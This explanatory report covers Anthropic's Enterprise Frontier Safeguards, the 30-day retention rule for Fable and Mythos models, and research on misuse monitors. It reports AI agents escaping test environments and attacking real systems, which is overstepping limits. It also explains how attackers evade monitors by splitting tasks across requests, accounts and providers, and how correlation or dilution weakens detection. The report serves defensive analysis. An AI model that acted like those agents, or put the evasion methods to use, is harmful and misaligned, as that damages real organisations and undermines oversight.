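# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: misuse monitoring for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on data the customer keeps

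## What is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and whom does it concern?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a system for detecting misuse of the most capable Claude AI models, which the US company Anthropic develops and sells. Software searches for suspicious patterns in how a business customer's staff and programs use Claude. The customer, not Anthropic, holds the records that the software searches, and the customer's employees investigate what it finds. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta (a trial release) to eligible customers on 23 November.

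Suppose a bank's analysts use Claude Fable 5.2, the newest of these models on general sale, to check a valuation, while programs running on the same model rewrite old code overnight. The bank keeps a record of every message to Claude and every answer in storage that it controls and rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon. If a thief steals an employee's credentials and uses the bank's account to prepare a cyberattack, a few ordinary-looking questions at a time, Anthropic's software detects the pattern across a rolling window of the stored record and alerts the bank's security team. The team opens the record and decides whether it shows a theft or a colleague testing the bank's own defences. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the arrangement requires no review by Anthropic employees. The security team does report back to Anthropic, as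 Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

Anthropic developed EFS with over 100 customers and consulted every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. In the announcement, Wells Fargo described the division of labour: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic chose these statements for a product launch. They are decent evidence of what large banks asked for, but they don't show how much misuse the software catches.

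The banks made their request because Anthropic began in June 2026 to require that all conversations with its strongest models be stored for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had previously kept it from storing anything. EFS is Anthropic's attempt to restore those customers' privacy while still monitoring for misuse.

### Basic terms

A *prompt* is everything a user or program sends to the model, including any documents, code or earlier conversation that accompany a question. The *response* is what the model returns, also called the "output" or "completion" in Anthropic's documents. An analyst at the bank may type prompts into a chat window, while programs send theirs through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another.

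An *agent* is a program in which the model plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, checks the results and carries on, sometimes for days. A single instruction from a person can set off a very large number of requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents on one job, and in some cases more than a thousand. No security team could read that traffic as it passes, so any monitoring has to be largely automatic.

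*Data retention* refers to the storage of prompts and responses after the model has answered, and to how long the provider keeps them. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), Anthropic does not store them "at rest" after returning the response, meaning that they pass through a computer's memory while the model works but are not kept in storage afterward. Anthropic makes exceptions where the law requires storage or where it needs the data to combat misuse, and it keeps the results that its safety filters produce.

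Those filters are *real-time classifiers*, separate AI systems that check a single request or response as it happens and can block it or pass it to a weaker model. A real-time classifier can work under ZDR because it needs only the current request. EFS adds cross-request monitoring, which compares many requests over time and across accounts, so somebody has to keep those requests.

ZDR now comes in three forms, and Anthropic's documents move between them quickly.

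- *Legacy ZDR* is the older arrangement, in which nobody keeps a monitoring record. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it does not extend to the Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic expressly authorises it.
- *EFS ZDR* is the new arrangement. Anthropic stores no prompts or responses, and the monitoring data, which the documentation calls Sealed Safety Data, goes to the customer's storage.
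- *Interim ZDR* is a temporary permission for eligible customers to use Fable models with zero retention until they can move to EFS.

A company can divide its Claude account into *workspaces*, each with its own settings. The bank might allow 30-day retention in its software engineers' workspace and keep Legacy ZDR, with older models, in its lawyers' workspace.

Under EFS, the customer can hold the *encryption key*, the secret value needed to read encrypted data, and so control who can read the stored data. In data-protection law, a *data processor* is a company that handles data on behalf of another. Anthropic is the processor when the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, but the cloud provider is the processor when the bank buys it through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec,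 2026) reports that in those two cases the cloud provider also operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

Most large companies gather their security alerts in one place with *security information and event management* (SIEM) software. EFS's alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, and a security team can feed them into its SIEM.

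### Fable, Mythos and the Covered Models list

Anthropic calls its most capable tier of models "Mythos-class" and sells it under two names with different permissions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through verification programmes for security work and for the life sciences.

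The split dates from April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* recounts that Anthropic then considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it put Fable 5 on general sale with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. With Fable 5.2, in most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests.

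These safeguards all act on the request at hand, so a patient attacker can stay below their threshold by splitting the work across several requests. Anthropic addresses this by designating the whole tier, both Fable and Mythos, as *Covered Models*, which fall under a separate set of data rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines such a model as one whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Six models were on the list in early December 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The definition mentions software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples of the relevant capabilities, but it gives no test score or other cut-off, so an outsider cannot work out in advance whether the next Claude model will join the list.

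From the day a model's designation takes effect, prompts and responses are stored for at least 30 days by default, and automated safety systems assess them. The same rules apply whether a customer buys the model from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic also enforces the retention requirement on its servers, which return an error message if an organisation without the required setting sends a request to Fable 5 over the Claude API.

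### From the June rule to the November beta

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designates both as Covered Models and brings in the 30-day retention rule |
| 31 August | Anthropic designates Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces EFS together with Fable 5.1 and offers interim ZDR to eligible customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases and designates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
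| 23 November | EFS enters public beta |

After the June release, government directives led Anthropic to withdraw both models for a time, a history that Gangwar (2026) calls "checkered" in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. The retention rule remained in force after the models returned. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the enterprise safeguards as part of a possible new playbook for releases, in which Anthropic has to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

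Anthropic announced the public beta on Monday 23 November, according to its own list of articles and Abdullahi, though the date is a little unclear because press reports appeared over three days. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered it that evening. Although the beta is called "public", only eligible organisations can join, and Anthropic sends them instructions. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, was still to come when the beta opened.

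### Which customers the change touches

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits the June rule to organisations that already had ZDR, whether through workspaces on Anthropic's own developer platform, through Claude Code (its programming agent) on an Enterprise plan, or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nothing changed for people on the consumer plans or for companies whose staff use the ordinary Claude chat application on an Enterprise plan, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations. These users do not need EFS and have nothing to configure.

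It is less clear what changes for businesses that use the API without a ZDR agreement. Anthropic said in June that they would see "no change", but its current API documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default", except with Covered Models. Read literally, the documentation means that if a small software firm switches from another Claude model to Fable 5.2, its prompts will start being stored for 30 days, even if it changes no settings. Such a firm may want to ask Anthropic which description applies to its account.

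An organisation that handles sensitive data does not necessarily need EFS, either. US hospitals and insurers that process health records can use a separate arrangement called HIPAA readiness, named after the American health-privacy law. It allows storage under strict controls and does not require immediate deletion, so Anthropic tells these customers that they do not also need ZDR. Whether they can use a Covered Model depends on their configuration.

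EFS concerns organisations whose obligations make it difficult to leave any data with Anthropic. Banks are the most visible example, but law firms with privileged documents and drug companies with safety reports have similar restrictions on who may read their material. EFS also concerns companies that build products on Claude and have made promises to their own customers, such as Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, and Cognition, which sells autonomous programming agents. For certain products of this kind, Anthropic allows the seller to pass the interim ZDR option on to eligible business customers, on terms the two companies agree.

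In early December an organisation with Legacy ZDR had four options. It could join the EFS beta if it was eligible and its platform supported EFS. It could use a Fable model under interim ZDR if Anthropic or the organisation's cloud provider approved, but only for internal business applications and for a limited time. Interim ZDR does not cover Mythos. It could accept 30-day retention in a single workspace. Or it could stay with Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Covered Model and which Anthropic recommends as the starting point for most everyday work.

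How much performance a customer gives up with that last choice depends on the job. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, against 49.1% for Fable 5.2, and it scores slightly higher on one rating of knowledge work. The gap is far wider on the Remote Labor Index, which draws its tasks from freelance projects, where Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%. A bank that mainly wants help with drafting and routine analysis can probably wait for EFS to mature, but one that wants to hand over whole projects has a stronger reason to deal with the retention question now.

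## Why does detecting some misuse require keeping conversations, and how well does it work?

Anthropic argues that conversations must be stored to catch attackers who split a harmful project into pieces that each look like ordinary engineering or office work, and spread them over several sessions, days or accounts. A real-time classifier is unlikely to block any one piece, and only comparing it with earlier requests can show that the pieces belong together. Anthropic therefore considers it "not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data.

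Detecting repeated attempts also requires keeping conversations. After a refusal, an attacker can send many slightly altered versions of a request, hoping one gets through. Hundreds of near-copies are much stronger evidence of misuse than one odd prompt. Anthropic cited such attempts as a reason for the June retention rule, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

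Such a system almost certainly needs some memory of earlier requests. It is less clear whether that memory has to contain the full text of conversations, and much of the evidence below concerns this question.

### A numerical illustration

This example uses invented figures to show why it helps to combine weak evidence. It does not describe how EFS calculates anything.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score, and the scores of innocent requests follow a bell curve. A careful attacker's requests score on average only half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than innocent ones. If the company accepts false alarms on 0.1% of innocent requests, the alarm threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the innocent average. About 0.5% of the attacker's requests would cross that threshold.

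If the system instead averages the scores of 64 requests from the same account, and the scores are independent, their random variations largely cancel. The standard deviation of the average is one eighth that of a single score, because the square root of 64 is 8. The attacker's average is still higher by half of a single score's standard deviation, which equals four standard deviations of the average and exceeds the threshold of 3.09. With false alarms still at 0.1% of innocent batches, the system catches the attacker about 82% of the time.

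A filter that scores each of the 64 requests separately would flag at least one of the attacker's requests about 27% of the time. But it would also flag at least one request in 6% of innocent batches, about sixty times the tolerated rate.

The improvement depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations on the same example show.

| Situation, with false alarms at 0.1% of innocent requests or batches | Chance of catching the attacker |
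|---|---|
| One request | 0.5% |
| 64 independent requests together | 82% |
| 64 requests whose scores have a correlation of 0.05 with one another | 13% |
| 64 requests split evenly over eight accounts that the system does not link | 32% (at least one account flagged) |
| 64 requests mixed with 576 ordinary requests on the same account | 3% |
| Only 16 of the 64 requests fall within the monitoring window | 14% |

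Correlation between an account's requests makes misuse surprisingly hard to detect. A bank's own security testers, for example, ask suspicious-looking questions all day, so the scores on their account rise together and averaging does not remove the effect. The system has to raise its threshold to avoid constantly flagging such people, and even a correlation of 0.05 removes most of the benefit of averaging.

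Splitting the work across accounts or mixing it into someone else's traffic has a similar effect, because related requests are no longer analyzed together. Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window of traffic but doesn't give its length, so it is unclear how well EFS can detect an attacker who spaces requests out. If the attacker sends half the requests to another company's model, neither provider has the whole series, however long each stores its part.

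### The cases behind the argument

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms, and their software kept track of the whole attack while giving Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic reports that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

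This is the best-documented example of harm that single requests did not reveal. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. However, the initial detection may not have needed stored conversations. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, and a counter can register that rate without storing any text. Investigators probably needed the conversations to identify the victims and reconstruct the operation, although Anthropic does not say which records it used.

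Pogorelec explains EFS with an example from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha and including two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many parallel subagents. The group's tools saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where the last had stopped. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

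An attacker with that kind of memory has an obvious advantage over a provider that deletes every conversation immediately. But Anthropic does not explain what first exposed the group, so the case is stronger evidence that such campaigns happen than that stored conversations catch them. The group also did not use the models covered by the retention rule. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which approved customers can still use under Legacy ZDR. Anthropic credits Fable's and Mythos's safeguards for the lack of malicious cyber activity on those models. That may be right, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

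The same report describes attackers who used other people's accounts. An API key is the secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to Anthropic. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one such key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, blending the malicious traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. In these cases the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

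For a bank this is probably the most persuasive reason to accept monitoring, because the bank would be the victim. It would pay for the attacker's usage, and the activity would appear under its name. Detecting a thief requires a history of how the account is normally used. Part of that history can be metadata, such as the number and timing of requests. Anthropic's investigators already compare unusual spikes in activity with an account's typical pattern, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The text matters more when the thief makes few requests. A few questions about a retailer's network would stand out on an account otherwise used to summarise contracts, even if they arrived during office hours. Three weeks is a long time for an intruder to keep using a stolen key, and Anthropic does not say to what extent stored text helped to find the stolen keys.

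EFS's second purpose is to catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. Anthropic found such failures in its own tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests, and by the following day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

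In each incident, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before its removal. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Before publishing, Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the incident.

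Nobody was looking for this behaviour when it happened, and Anthropic could search for it later only because it had kept the full transcripts. The earliest incidents dated from April, so a strict 30-day limit would have erased their transcripts well before the July review. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and contained no customer data. The models also ran without the safeguards on its public models, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are a strong argument for keeping text so that someone can reread it with a new question in mind. They are less relevant to comparing requests across accounts, because each break-in was visible within a single run.

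### How well do such monitors perform?

Academic research supports the claim that checking each request on its own misses misuse spread across several requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of dangerous tasks that leading models consistently refuse and weaker open models cannot solve. The researchers found that splitting such tasks into harmless-looking queries effectively helped attackers, and they identified "stateful" defences, which remember earlier queries, as a promising response.

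The 2026 study of distributed agent attacks tested such a defence. Brown and colleagues simulated hacking campaigns split across separate user accounts and hid them among ordinary programming and web-chat conversations, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught essentially all attacks confined to a single conversation when allowed false alarms on 5% of sessions. It caught only about 20% of the distributed attacks at modest false-alarm rates.

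The stateful monitor first scores each new request for suspicion. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to cluster the request with similar ones from other users. If the request looks suspicious on its own, or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most relevant requests together and decides whether they form a single campaign. Because this last step is rare, the delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

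The stateful monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one, before they reached their most harmful stages. For two months, testers with full knowledge of the design tried to defeat it, and the researchers used the findings to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts, which fits Anthropic's point about repeated attempts.

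These results are encouraging but don't transfer easily to EFS. The monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and misuse at a real company is likely to be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The monitor could also compare all users' requests in one place. Under EFS, each customer's record stays in that customer's own storage, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the system can connect an attacker's activity at one company with activity at another. However, the monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do considerably better.

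How well monitoring works also depends on whether an alarm comes in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assembles about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tests 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into between three and thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent reads a malicious instruction in material such as an email (prompt injection). The collection also includes harmless counterparts and versions in which the agent refuses, so a monitor cannot score well just by flagging alarming words.

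The usual measure for such tests is the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions reached 0.95 on the split-up tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on prompt injection.

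The monitors did much worse when the researchers scored them on where in the transcript the first alarm came. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell between the point where the agent first committed to something harmful and the point where the attacker's goal was complete. In one example, this period ran from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the damage was done. Every monitor located the harm poorly on the split-up tasks.

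Late alarms still have some value for a system that searches stored records, because a security team can revoke a stolen key and limit further damage. But the team cannot take back data that an attacker has already copied. Pramod and colleagues also warn that benchmark results probably overstate real-world safety, because real attackers can invent methods that the benchmark lacks. A single AI model wrote all the agents' replies in the collection. Each test also covered only one transcript at a time, so the figure of 0.95 does not measure the ability to link accounts.

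By August 2025 Anthropic was using what it calls hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its description of its safeguards. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse at the account level. The description gives no figures for how much misuse this method finds or how often it is wrong.

Neither the announcement nor the press coverage of the beta includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for EFS. Customers therefore cannot estimate from published figures how many attacks the system would miss, or how many innocent employees their security teams would investigate. The academic numbers are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the mix of traffic and the threshold for an alarm.

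### Could the system keep signals instead of conversations?

The numerical example above needs only the 64 scores, not the text. A provider could in principle calculate a score, a short summary or an embedding for each request, delete the conversation, and compare only these derived signals. It could then delete the signals after a few days. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and its hierarchical summarisation compares summaries.

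Some research also suggests that reading more text does not always improve detection. Pramod and colleagues cite Arike and others, who found that monitors often perform better when they read less. Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that simply read more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

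A derived signal preserves only what its designers thought to measure. If every piece of a harmful project scores as harmless, adding up the scores won't reveal the misuse, so the system has to examine how the pieces fit together. Brown and colleagues' monitor uses embeddings to find related requests, but a language model then reads the requests themselves to make the final judgment. Deleting the text also rules out reviews like the one that uncovered the July incidents, where the question arose months after the events. Security teams also need the text to check alarms, because a summary stating that an employee "explored network access" would not let them tell a thief from a colleague doing authorised testing.

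Derived signals can also expose confidential information. A useful summary of a privileged legal memo reveals part of the memo, so a law firm would want to control who can read the summary too.

The case for keeping text is strongest for investigation and for searching old records with new questions. It is weaker for initial detection than Anthropic's wording suggests, because nobody has published a comparison of EFS with a version that uses only derived signals. One compromise would be to keep text only for requests that already look somewhat suspicious, much as Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps a store of suspicious requests for each cluster. That would store far less sensitive material, but it would lose the requests that looked innocent when they arrived.

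## What did the 30-day retention rule require, and why did customers resist it?

When Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule on 9 June 2026, companies with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up for any work that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Many declined, and Anthropic announced an alternative less than three months later.

Most of the early criticism was about the terms themselves, not anything Anthropic had done with the data. The models had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic disabled them to comply with a US export-control directive (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned around 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

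### What Anthropic kept and who could read it

The rule covers the full text of prompts and responses. A programming agent sends the model the files it is editing, so a month of its prompts may contain much of a company's source code. Hacker News user pseudosavant raised this point in a thread titled *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic deletes each day's data after 30 days, so a hypothetical bank that made 100,000 requests a day would have about three million of them in Anthropic's storage at any time.

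Anthropic deletes the data automatically unless its automated safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it longer. According to Anthropic's API documentation, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The exception for flagged data also applies under ZDR, so ZDR customers had already accepted it. For them, the June rule added the storage of all unflagged data.

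Anthropic gives the retention period as 30 days in its article on the rule and as "at least 30 days" in its list of Covered Models. In the launch announcement, it promised deletion after 30 days "in almost all cases", and pseudosavant took "almost" to mean that Anthropic could hold data for as long as it wanted. That overstates Anthropic's discretion, since it names the exceptions and gives a limit for flagged content. But a customer can't know in advance which conversations a classifier will flag, so it can't promise its own clients that everything will be deleted after a month.

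By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Anthropic says that a tamper-proof log records each access and that reviewers cannot suppress it. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. These controls are sensible, but Anthropic's article doesn't say how many reviewers there are or how often they open a customer's conversation. It gives automated flagging only as an example, so there may be other reasons for opening one.

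Anthropic also promised in June not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, but it could still use the data to improve its safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) lists reducing false alarms and catching new kinds of attack among the stated aims. The EFS terms are stricter. Pogorelec reports that neither models nor classifiers are trained on the information.

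Anthropic gave more detail in a technical white paper that it made available through its Trust Center, a website for security documents. JetStream Security identifies the paper as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. In July, Anthropic's article on the rule referred readers to the paper for the "threat model", the kinds of attack on the stored data that the controls have to withstand. According to Forrester, the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The version of the article that followed the September launch no longer mentions the paper.

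### How the rule works on each platform

Customers with ZDR have to turn retention on before they can use a Covered Model. Where they buy Claude determines how they turn it on and who then holds the data.

| Where the customer uses Claude | How it turns retention on | Who handles the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, directly or through Claude Platform on AWS | A setting for each workspace | Anthropic |
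| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan | A setting that the account's primary owner controls, or a separate test organisation | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | A setting in the customer's cloud environment | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | A separate Azure subscription, if the existing one has ZDR | Anthropic, as data processor |
| Amazon Bedrock | A command that changes the account's or project's retention mode | Amazon, under the current terms |

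A bank that limits retention to its engineers' workspace can't use the account's default workspace for them, because the default always follows the organisation-wide setting.

The arrangement limits how much data Anthropic stores, but it depends on people using the right workspace. If an engineer pastes a confidential legal memo into a prompt in the workspace with retention, Anthropic stores the memo too.

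### The change at Amazon Bedrock

The rule caused particular trouble on Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud platform that offers models from several developers. Before Fable 5, prompts and responses on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, and the developers never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* credits this guarantee with getting Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews.

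AWS controls retention through four modes, ordered from strictest to most permissive. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock rejects requests from accounts set to a stricter mode than that minimum.

| Mode | What AWS does with prompts and responses |
|---|---|
| `none` | Stores nothing and shares nothing |
| `default` | Follows the model's own retention policy, without giving data to the developer |
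| `aws_review` | Stores data and may have its own staff read it, if the developer requires human review |
| `provider_data_share` | Allowed sharing with the developer under the June terms; now shares nothing and works like `aws_review` |

In June, Fable 5 accepted only the `provider_data_share` setting. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers had to send a command to opt in because the setting had no button.

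Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, strongly criticised the change in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*. A single command could change the setting for a whole account, and anyone with a suitable key could run it before the security team knew the option existed. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning sharing on. It published instructions for blocking sharing across an organisation later, without announcing them. The command could also be recorded in a different log from most Bedrock activity, where existing monitoring tools might miss it.

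Farris also noticed that AWS said the data left AWS, while Anthropic's support article said that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the data on storage inside AWS. That would have helped little for a company with strict disclosure rules, since Anthropic's staff could have read the text either way.

AWS changed the arrangement in the first week of September, when Fable 5.1 went on sale. In its weekly summary of 7 September, AWS (2026) calls `aws_review` a "new" mode, in which AWS keeps the data and its own staff carry out the review. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a related edit to AWS's service terms on 2 September, which removed the mention of a data-processing addendum for transfers to Anthropic. Customers who had already chosen `provider_data_share` didn't have to do anything,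 because AWS now treats it as a legacy setting.

The new mode settled who holds the data, but Fable traffic on Bedrock is still stored for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may still read it. AWS's documents differ on how much staff may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits any human review to traffic that classifiers have flagged, whereas *Data retention* allows review "on any request". A law firm would want to know which description is binding before sending privileged documents.

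Bedrock customers can let their requests go to other regions when their own is busy, and AWS then stores the data in whichever region handled the request. A company that has promised to keep data in one country therefore has to check that setting as well as the retention mode.

### Why customers objected

Banks, law firms and drug companies operate under rules about who may read certain information. According to Anthropic, many wanted their own employees, who were already trained and cleared for the work, to check any alarms. Careful reviewers and complete access logs at Anthropic could reduce the risk of a leak, but they could not make the disclosure permissible, because the reviewers would still be outsiders.

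Adding a vendor that holds sensitive data also takes a lot of work. A bank may have to tell all its customers about the new vendor, update contracts and satisfy its internal rules on storage and auditing. InfoQ also lists tasks required by data-protection law, such as revising the list of subprocessors (companies that handle data on behalf of another processor) and checking the legal basis for each use. This work was especially unwelcome to Bedrock customers, who had approved AWS so that they would not have to approve each model's developer.

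US healthcare organisations need a contract called a business associate agreement before they share patient data with a supplier. InfoQ quotes a Bedrock user who had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would now have to sign one too. AWS's September change probably removed most of this difficulty, because Anthropic no longer receives the data.

For European customers, Farris raised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. The concern is fair, but European customers of Bedrock were already exposed to the law because AWS is also an American company. ZDR protects customers better than their choice of supplier does, because a supplier can't hand over conversations it didn't store. InfoQ quotes an anonymous German practitioner who called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies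 to agree, but one such comment is weak evidence of how many did.

The research firm Forrester criticised the rule for overriding agreements that customers had already negotiated. Zero-retention contracts no longer covered traffic on the new models, and customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms by staying with older models, but that becomes less attractive with each release if the rule always applies to Anthropic's most capable models.

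Forrester also warned that a company's suppliers could adopt Fable 5 before the company itself had decided to. Suppose a bank refuses the model but sends its contracts to a firm that sells document-review software. If that firm switches to Fable 5 under the standard terms, Anthropic or a cloud provider still stores the bank's contracts for 30 days. Forrester advised companies to assess the risk of such vendors more strictly and to write explicit AI and data obligations into vendor contracts.

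Forrester made a weaker point when it connected the 30-day period to a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and called safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". As Forrester describes it, the order concerns access to models, so it is not evidence that the government can see customers' conversations.

Some organisations acted on their objections. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions, which are less useful to the foundation once someone else has stored them.

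The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data and permits storing it with a legal basis and for a justified duration, so Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad. For many companies, the retention rule meant a new legal assessment, which could take months, rather than a ban.

### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic responded mostly by explaining what it would do with the data. It wrote that the policy was "not motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data", and that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission. It also pointed to the deletion schedule and the restrictions on reviewers. It left the terms for its other models unchanged.

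These assurances address the suspicion that Anthropic wanted the conversations for itself well, but they help much less with the problems of a law firm that must keep documents away from outsiders or a bank that would have to amend hundreds of contracts. Anthropic reports that the companies it consulted generally understood the security benefits of retention but often found it difficult to use models that required it. This is Anthropic's own account of its customers' views, but it fits the objections they raised in public.

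In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors did not adopt something similar. That month OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its models without retaining customers' conversations.

### The consultation and interim ZDR

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on EFS, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue). Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk worked with Anthropic on what a systemically important bank would need. They considered who should hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

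Large companies already watch for misuse by their own staff, and Anthropic reports that its customers wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. They did not ask Anthropic to stop monitoring, but they worried about whether its automated systems would meet their regulators' standards. Wells Fargo's security chief, named as Munish Kumar Sharma in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said the bank had helped shape the design.

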